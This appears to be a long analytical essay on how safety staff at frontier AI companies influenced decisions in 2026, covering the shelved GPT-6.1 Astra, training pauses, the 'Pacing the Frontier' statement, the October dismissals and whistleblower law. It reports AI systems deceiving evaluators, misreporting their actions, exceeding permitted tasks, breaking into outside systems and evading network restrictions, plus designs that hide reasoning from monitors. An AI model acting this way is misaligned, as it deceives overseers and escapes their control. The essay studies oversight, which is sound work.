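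OpenAI's safety staff had an unusually visible success in September 2026. On the 28th, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

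Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, saying that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the newspaper did not identify the evaluations. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had also made progress on "laziness", a model's tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult, but had to choose between a more persistent model and one that reliably stayed within its limits.

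The safety tests were probably necessary for this decision, since without them nobody at OpenAI would have had the comparison with the earlier model. But they were probably not enough on their own. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up less by shelving an update than it would have by shelving its only good model. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, regardless of catastrophic risk. And the decision followed a summer in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and got into an Australian health system database.

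OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its tests might not have detected sandbagging, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks later because of poor alignment scores. A measured decline may count for more in a release decision than a worry about what the tests can't measure. Or OpenAI may have become more cautious between the two decisions, after a further incident on 20 September. Both explanations are plausible, and two decisions are too few to distinguish between them.

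Regulators seem to have played little direct part in OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1, which Jackson (2026) calls "seemingly unilateral" in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. He gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit, but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release its own potentially dangerous product. Insiders have a practical reason to agree, because a company that makes such a decision alone can reverse it without anyone else's approval.

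### The pauses of 2026 and Anthropic's policy rewrite

Incidents explain more of the training pauses that year. OpenAI says that after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

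OpenAI also paused parts of its work on Astra that August because of what the model might be able to do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically for that reason. Of all the pauses, this looks most like a response to staff assessments of a model, but it came only weeks after the break-in.

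The next pause followed another incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline during a training run got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools until it had further precautions in place. Growing press coverage of rogue agents must have made OpenAI's leaders more nervous. But OpenAI's own monitor discovered this incident and the company disclosed it on 25 September, so reporters did not force it to admit what had happened.

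At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A month later, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Insiders seem to have had more influence on what the companies did during the pauses than on whether they paused. Safety staff worked at both companies before the incidents, and their warnings had not led to any comparable public pause. Without safety researchers, OpenAI would probably still have stopped some training after its agents attacked another company. Its other staff would also have known to fix the network controls, which is ordinary security work. But strengthening alignment training and deciding what a monitor should look for take people who have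 studied the problem.

The incident of 20 September shows how a formal role could matter even after a monitor raises an alert. If the person who received the alert had been authorized to stop the run immediately, the agent might have had much less time online. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the delay, such as finding out what the agent was doing. Still, it would help for insiders to settle in advance who can stop a training run at night.

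When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. An insider can remind managers of a written pledge, which is easier than persuading them from scratch that they ought to stop, but only until the leadership removes the pledge.

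The rewrite may not have been a defeat for safety staff. Karnofsky, who led it, is worried about catastrophic risk, and he defended the change on its merits. Other safety researchers disagreed. Competitive pressure may have changed the policy, or some insiders may have won an argument with others about whether the old rule did any good. Probably both happened, since the argument for the change was largely about competition.

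The companies' pledges were a poor guide to what they did. Anthropic paused some work six months after dropping its promise to pause, and OpenAI, which had weakened a similar commitment, stopped training more than once. These pauses lasted weeks and followed embarrassing events. Nobody yet knows whether either company would pause for long over a danger that had not caused an incident.

### Informal persuasion

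Most decisions about an AI system never reach a formal review. For example, an engineer chooses what to log, or a manager moves two people to another project. A safety researcher who hears about such a decision in time can often change it with a conversation. If a problem takes two weeks to fix and the researcher raises it three months before a launch, the team can fix it alongside other work. Raising it only one week before delays the launch by a week, and the request then needs an executive's approval.

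The best evidence on how insiders gain or lose influence comes from studies of ethics staff, who mostly work on problems like discrimination and privacy. For their 2023 study *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and colleagues held semi-structured interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in the technology industry. They found that employees' practices did not match their companies' ethics policies. Without strong support from the organisation, the interviewees had to push for new practices themselves.

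The study describes three obstacles for ethics staff. They struggled to get their work prioritised in companies organised around product launches. Their concerns were hard to quantify, while the companies rewarded people for improving metrics. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from the knowledge and relationships their work relied on. People who raised ethical problems therefore took on a lot of personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

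The ten would probably face all three problems. Metrics are easier for them than for ethics staff, because they can count how often a model lies about its work or attempts sabotage in a honeypot. That may be part of why two evaluations could help stop GPT-6.1 Astra. Reorganisations could hurt them more, because a small group might rely on one friendly manager and would have to start again if that manager moved.

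Another 2023 study, *It's about power* by David Gray Widder and colleagues, used a survey of 115 people and 21 interviews to examine software engineers' own ethical concerns. It included people outside the large technology companies. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns because of insecure personal circumstances and their organisations' incentives. Widder and colleagues concluded that teaching engineers to recognise ethical problems is not enough, and they also need to build collective power to solve them.

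Neither study measures how often persuasion succeeds, and people who had frustrating experiences may be more willing to be interviewed. Both studies also concern harms that most managers already understand. Someone worried about scheming first has to explain what it is, though executives at frontier AI companies have at least heard of it.

Leike's experience at OpenAI suggests that seniority and a clear argument aren't always enough to change a company's decisions. He co-led the Superalignment team and had direct access to the leadership, but had disagreed with them about the company's core priorities for quite some time. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that after resigning he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Evidence can settle a disagreement about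 whether a model is dangerous, but it is much less useful when both sides know the risks and still want different things.

### Why researchers have bargaining power

When persuasion fails, employees can make it hard for the company to ignore them. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that AI researchers may be the most powerful workforce in modern history because there are so few of them. A technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but standout researchers were receiving $5 million or more a year, and a company can't quickly train replacements because the expertise takes years to acquire.

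Suppose an engineer is worth $20 million a year to a company beyond her pay, and replacing her takes six months. Losing her would cost the company $10 million, so it should accept a safety measure that costs up to $10 million if it believes she would otherwise leave. If 20 such engineers make the same demand, the company could lose $200 million, and perhaps much more if nobody is left who can run the project.

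These invented figures apply to people who build models. A careless company would see a safety researcher's departure as a smaller loss, and might even welcome it. The ten can therefore bargain effectively only if some of the company's most valued engineers join them, which is another reason not to waste those engineers' time.

The commentary also acknowledges that leaders control the budgets for training runs, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and that when frustrated employees resign, others take their place. Perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. The investor suggests that staff could organise for an elected representative on the board, or for works councils, which advise executives on behalf of employees. The researchers' position may also weaken as AI systems take over more of their work, because an engineer has less bargaining power if an AI agent could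 do their job next year.

The most successful use of this power so far did not favour safety. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. He returned within days. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that several employees known for their safety concerns, including Leike and Kokotajlo, apparently did not sign, though Leike did call on the board to resign. The few employees who were more worried about safety had no comparable threat to make.

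Employees who share a concern still need to know that others share it. Suppose 50 researchers would each sign a letter if at least 20 others had. Nobody will sign first if names appear publicly one at a time, but all 50 can sign if an organiser collects the names privately and publishes them together. Employees of Google and OpenAI made a similar point in a letter on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They wrote that the US government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

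### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint action on catastrophic risk was a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. By the next day the number had passed 1,200 (Fortune, 2026), and it eventually reached at least 1,386.

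The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

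Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who signed the open letter, guessed that its 1,386 signatories were about 8–10% of all frontier company employees, which would mean a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Andrew Trask instead counted signatories shortly after publication and divided by the number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Wang's post and gives Trask's figures.

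| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

Even if all 1,386 signers had worked at these three companies, which they did not, they would be only 5.3% of Trask's total. Wang's guess therefore looks high, unless many of the people in that total don't really work on AI. Olson's column gave a total of about 11,000 employees, which would put the share above 12%, but that count was months older. In any case, many more employees signed than work full-time on safety.

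The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, Pachocki and Chen of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. Such prominent support helped it get attention, but also shows how little the statement demanded of the companies, since a chief executive can sign a request to the government without changing anything at their own company.

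Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from current security problems to AI replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate, but defended it because stronger wording would have drawn fewer signatures, and he is probably right about that. But many signatories never agreed to a pause, which limits the statement's use in arguing for one later.

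Mowshowitz also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic supplied almost half of the signatures and xAI few or none. In Shlegeris's scenario this is a serious weakness, because the support was strongest where insiders need it least. A researcher at a careless company can still show the list to a manager as evidence that respected people elsewhere are worried.

In September, Anthropic's leaders urged AI companies to slow down, and Altman backed the idea, according to Free Press Journal. The statement may have made this easier by showing them that their own staff and rivals would not object. But Amodei had signed it himself, and further incidents had happened in the meantime, so the signatories should not get all the credit. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, became more optimistic that people would handle AI sensibly, largely because of the statement.

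### Raising an alarm outside

An insider who has failed to change a decision can tell the public, a regulator or a journalist, but most don't, even when they leave. In one discussion, Shlegeris says that most of the people he knows who left because they thought their company wasn't cautious enough have not directly criticised it. Another participant counted around six people who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies.

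Joe Rogero, who advises engineers not to join frontier AI companies, has three doubts about taking a job at one in order to sound an alarm. The first is that access depends on seniority, so a newcomer will rarely see the most sensitive information. This doubt applies less to people in security or infrastructure, who may see an alert before any executive does.

Rogero's second doubt is that a whistleblower gets only one chance. Even if the law prevents the company from firing them, the company will probably move them away from sensitive work. Insiders therefore have a reason to wait for better evidence before they speak, and may wait too long. Suppose the chance that policymakers would believe a warning is 20% today, 50% in six months and 80% in a year, while the chance that it still comes in time falls from 90% to 60% and then 20%. The chance that a warning is both believed and in time is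 then 18% today, 30% in six months and 16% in a year. An insider who knew these numbers would speak after six months, but real insiders don't know them and can easily talk themselves into waiting another month.

One reply is that insiders can raise smaller alarms more than once. Williams publicly voiced his worry about Astra while working at OpenAI, and hundreds of his colleagues signed "Pacing the Frontier". Rogero also considers insiders quietly telling allies about important developments, but thinks the benefits are even more doubtful because of confidentiality rules and limited access. Even mild criticism may carry some risk. OpenAI fired Wang and two other outspoken safety researchers in October 2026, though the two sides dispute the reasons, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*.

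The third doubt is that a warning has to be clear, but there will probably be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious. Rogero thinks there is already plenty of evidence of reckless behaviour for those who can recognise it. An insider can't tell what policymakers or the public would accept as proof, and what looks damning to a researcher may look like a technical detail to everyone else.

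A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggested that whistleblowing and anonymous leaking would go well with the work of producing concrete evidence of risk. This is the best reply to the third doubt. If a safety team has spent a year making its tests repeatable and its logs readable, outside experts can check its evidence instead of having to trust an employee who resigns and writes only that the company is reckless.

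Leike's public criticism in 2024 gives some idea of what a senior insider can achieve without such material. His posts got wide coverage, and within days Altman and Brockman publicly promised to keep improving OpenAI's safety work. They said they would accept release delays to meet their safety standards. OpenAI disbanded his team anyway and said it would spread the work across the company, according to Axios. He had complained about priorities and compute, without identifying a particular model that needed to be stopped. A warning about a specific model might get a stronger response, particularly if it included the logs.

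## How insiders lose their place

Insiders can gather evidence, argue with managers or give an informed warning only while they can see what their company is doing. They lose that access if they leave, or if the company fires them or closes their team. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because its staff talk to reporters and reporters watch it closely. A more secretive company could treat its safety staff worse without outsiders hearing about it.

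### Four teams at OpenAI

OpenAI closed three teams concerned with advanced AI between May 2024 and early 2026. In August 2026, reporters wrote that it had disbanded a fourth, Preparedness, but the company denies this.

| Team | Main work | End of the team | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI systems more intelligent than people | May 2024, with about 25 people left | Its research teams would take over the work |
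| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | Its members would join other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Early 2026, with seven people | A routine reorganisation |
| Preparedness | Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Disputed | It did not disband the team |

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in the same week that the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it had begun weeks earlier to move the team's work into its research teams. Many of the team's members had already left. Transformer checked ten contributors to a December 2023 announcement of the team's research grants, excluding administrative and communications staff, and found that only three still worked at OpenAI in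 May 2024.

AGI Readiness ended when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. He wrote that he wanted fewer limits on what he could publish, and that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI. Mission Alignment did little technical safety work, so its closure matters less here. Its head, Josh Achiam, stayed at OpenAI as "chief futurist".

The dispute about Preparedness is hard to settle because the team had been changing for two years. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced in April 2025 that he had stepped down and become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, while a committee called the Safety Advisory Group handled all governance.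 Whether the team still exists depends on whether a team needs its own head, staff and budget, or only people somewhere in the company doing the work.

### Whether safety lost standing

OpenAI's explanation for spreading the work out is plausible. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can hear about a new method while there is still time to change it. Chen gave staff a similar reason when OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in 2026. According to Axios, Google and Meta have also scattered safety teams, saying the work should happen throughout the company. Critics replied that a separate team is the best way to get resources and a say in decisions.

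Suppose a company spreads 20 safety researchers evenly across ten research groups. Before a launch, each group's manager borrows its two safety researchers for half their time, and this continues because another launch always follows. The company has then lost the equivalent of ten full-time safety researchers, although nobody decided to cut safety work. If the 20 had been a separate team, an executive would have had to announce and defend halving it.

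Spreading safety researchers across other teams probably suits monitoring and product safeguards, which require constant contact with other engineers. It is a poor fit for research on future systems, the kind Superalignment was set up to do, because no product team needs the results this year.

Superalignment is also the clearest case of a team losing its standing, but most of that loss happened while the team still existed. Managers were already refusing its requests for compute, even though the company had publicly pledged it 20%. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment provide much weaker evidence, since AGI Readiness lost its leader and Mission Alignment mostly did communications.

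More than two years after Superalignment closed, OpenAI's safety tests helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company accepted a large increase in computing costs to pay for monitoring. OpenAI can evidently act on safety results without that team. But it took both steps after its agents had attacked another company, and neither step replaces long-term research. Outsiders could learn much more from figures for staff and compute before and after each closure, but OpenAI gave no headcount when the Future of Life Institute asked for one.

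The ten insiders should probably hand ownership of their safeguards to other teams early. A monitor has a good chance of outlasting the team that invented it if the security staff run it and the infrastructure staff maintain its logs.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, dates the firings to 1 October 2026. The three had been working much as Shlegeris hoped insiders would and were unusually free to complain. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

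The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve chain of thought, the written reasoning that lets people monitor a model. In the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, asked companies in a written proposal not to build them. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki.

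By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

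On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing Signal messages with him. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

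OpenAI had some reason to worry about its secrets. The Free Press Journal reports that a few weeks earlier, authorities had arrested a man on suspicion of bugging sensitive discussions in the company's meeting rooms.

### What the two sides dispute

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave him no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post in full, including the line "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

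Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang says the company fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody what it contained. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason for Wang's dismissal less clear.

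OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was only part of the reason for the firings. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

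Both sides agree that there was a leak inquiry and that some of the contacts with outsiders took place, but they disagree about whether anyone mishandled sensitive information and whether the stated reasons were the real ones. The three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being a source for the article. OpenAI says its investigation found a serious breach of trust that the researchers have not described in public. OpenAI has not described it either, possibly for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

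The public evidence is too thin to show retaliation or to justify firing three people. Balesni has suggested a less sinister explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of him wished the firings had come from a badly run investigation combined with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

Even an honest leak inquiry would tend to implicate people like these three, because investigators look for staff who know something sensitive and talk to outsiders. A researcher who campaigns against a secret model design, and whose job includes helping an outside evaluator, fits that description better than almost anyone else in the company. Insiders who work with outsiders are therefore at some risk even when their managers have nothing against them.

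### The earlier case of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on that team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the firings followed an internal investigation into alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says the document he had shared with three outside researchers was harmless brainstorming.

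Aschenbrenner says OpenAI wanted him gone because of a memo he wrote criticising its security, which he sent to the board after a major security incident, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*. By his account, OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board, then looked for grounds to dismiss him. He says the company told him explicitly that it would not have fired him without the memo.

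If that is true, it is stronger evidence of retaliation than anything public about the 2026 case, in which OpenAI has consistently denied that safety concerns played a part. In both cases, OpenAI accused a researcher who had raised an unwelcome concern of mishandling information, and the researcher replied that the contact with outsiders had been normal. An insider planning to take a complaint to the board would do well to first get written permission for any outside contacts.

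### The letter and what followed

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and the rest of the safety field, and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

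An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed with these recommendations. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it was sincere, so clear rules would be a better early test. Anthropic has at least written down its exceptions. Its staff are supposed to share information with METR unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architectures.

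When rules are unclear, small risks of losing one's job add up. Suppose a researcher talks to an outside evaluator once a week and thinks each conversation has a 0.2% chance of getting her fired. Over 50 weeks, the chance is 9.5% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). She may well say less, or let a colleague talk to the evaluator instead. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but some of them have very likely become more careful.

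Constantin reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, requesting answers by 13 November. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three people OpenAI had fired shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

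On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The three had feared that it would use the dismissals as an excuse to end such work altogether, and it did not. But all three regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's earlier pledge, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Why people leave

The comments on *Ten people on the inside* give three explanations for why worried staff leave: they quit in protest, they could not do the work they wanted, or they found the workplace unpleasant. Shlegeris mostly believed the last, based on his conversations with people who had left.

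Real departures are rarely so easy to classify. Leike's fits all three explanations, since he complained about compute and the company's priorities and said he had reached a breaking point with its leadership. Kokotajlo's looks more like a protest, since he said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. John Schulman's looks more like a search for a better job. Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 and moved about six months later to a startup founded by Mira Murati.

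Public statements probably exaggerate the share of people who leave in protest, because someone who left because they were tired has little reason to publish a letter. Shlegeris's private conversations are better evidence, though people who talk to him are more likely than most to care about his concerns.

A researcher's reason for wanting to leave matters because each problem has a different remedy. A modest compute budget might keep someone who can't run experiments. Someone who dreads going to work might stay for two or three good colleagues. Neither would do much to keep a researcher who believes the company is about to do something terrible. Keeping that researcher would require the company to change its plans.

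The best-known protest of 2026 came in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and warned that some of the people building AI saw a real chance that it would kill everyone. KJZZ reported that his message spread widely and attracted lawmakers' attention. Amodei and Altman endorsed a slowdown soon afterwards, although the summer's incidents and their own staff's statement had also put pressure on them to do so.

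Coxon's resignation shows how those who leave can depend on those who stay. He described METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which came out days before he quit, as a moment of shock. METR wrote the report with help from Korbak, who was still at OpenAI. By Shlegeris's argument, one more concerned person adds relatively little at the company Coxon left. If one of three safety researchers at a careless company resigned, the team would lose a third of its members, so the publicity would have to achieve much more to be worth it.

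Other departures in 2026 attracted less attention. The lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports resigned in October, within weeks of the three dismissals. A few resignations cannot show whether safety staff leave more often than other employees, who also change jobs frequently in a growing industry.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

For years, OpenAI employees who wanted to explain why they had resigned could lose a lot of money for doing so. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and those who signed were forbidden to mention that the agreement existed.

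Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company. By his own account, the equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth, and few people would give up that much for the same freedom.

Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, had not known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He may not have read them closely. Within days of the first article, OpenAI said it would drop the terms and release former employees from them.

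So the silence of people who left before then is weak evidence that they had no complaints. Even after the change, former employees must still keep company secrets, and they may stay quiet to protect friendships or future jobs.

The dispute soon led to wider demands. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that they asked AI companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against anyone who publicly shares confidential information about risks after other ways of raising them have failed. This would protect disclosures to the press, which is much more than companies usually accept.

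That July, five senators took up part of the complaint in a letter to Altman. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*, they wrote after employees said OpenAI had rushed its safety tests and anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. OpenAI required its suppliers to protect employees from retaliation for reporting concerns, and the senators asked whether it did the same for its own employees, according to a copy of the letter from Senator Schatz's office.

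### When a company stops hiring worried people

Public disputes can also affect people who have not yet joined. A commenter under Shlegeris's post warned that a company might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment. The company wouldn't have to announce this. A manager choosing between equally good candidates could pick the one who has never signed an open letter.

Suppose a company has 20 worried researchers. If a fifth of them leave each year and the company hires four more, the group stays at 20. If hiring falls to one a year, the group shrinks to about ten after five years and eventually settles at five. This can happen without anyone being fired, and the remaining researchers may not notice until the decline is hard to reverse.

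The warning gives insiders a reason to consider how a public protest will affect later recruits, but it is a poor reason to stay silent about something serious. If a company will only hire worried people who never object, its safety staff will not be much use in an emergency.

There is little evidence that a leading company has adopted such a policy. Google DeepMind's safety team still looks for people who think AGI could threaten humanity, and OpenAI praised the three researchers for being willing to speak up, even as it defended firing them. But a quiet preference would leave little evidence, and its effect would appear first at companies that already have few such people.

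### What whistleblower law protects

The "Right to Warn" letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough. That law mostly protects people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer who finds signs of scheming may have found something dangerous but legal.

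California partly closed this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its special protections apply to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting it. The same protections cover reports that the company has broken the act.

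The act protects an employee's report only if it goes to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

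This would help an insider who reports that a model has tried to escape, but the act leaves out many other situations:

- A report to a journalist, the public or a nonprofit such as METR is not on the list.
- Contractors do not count as employees, and neither do most engineers outside safety roles. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but a legal danger may fall outside it.
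- A catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act also limits the kinds of incident that count, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model evading control.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who were dismissed in October, worked on safety, so SB 53 might well apply to them. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt would probably not count as protected reports. Warnings to their managers might, but a court would have to decide whether a worry about future model designs described a specific and substantial danger, and whether the warnings contributed to the dismissals. xAI fired Devin Kim, the engineer suing it, in September 2025, so he could not use SB 53's protections if they apply only to later dismissals.

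California's attorney general would probably welcome reports from inside OpenAI, which he sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. The state still has to prove these allegations. An employee who took the details to the attorney general would have a stronger claim to protection than one who took them to a reporter.

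Protection from dismissal does not oblige managers to act on a warning. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to be done quickly so that the models could be released on time.

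## Outside evaluators working inside the company

A company can respond to an unwelcome finding by declining to renew the embedded evaluators' arrangement, narrowing what it covers or taking longer to answer their questions, even though it can't fire people it doesn't employ. None of these responses looks like punishment from the outside.

Evaluators usually can't change the company's systems either. METR's *Updates* page records two exercises from 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that a company uses to monitor its own AI agents, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities both times. An insider on the monitoring team could have started fixing a flaw the day they found it, but the outsiders had to report it and rely on the company to give someone time to fix it.

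Evaluators also need the company to invite them, and the careless company in Shlegeris's scenario has little reason to do so unless a law or public pressure makes refusing them more awkward than accepting them.

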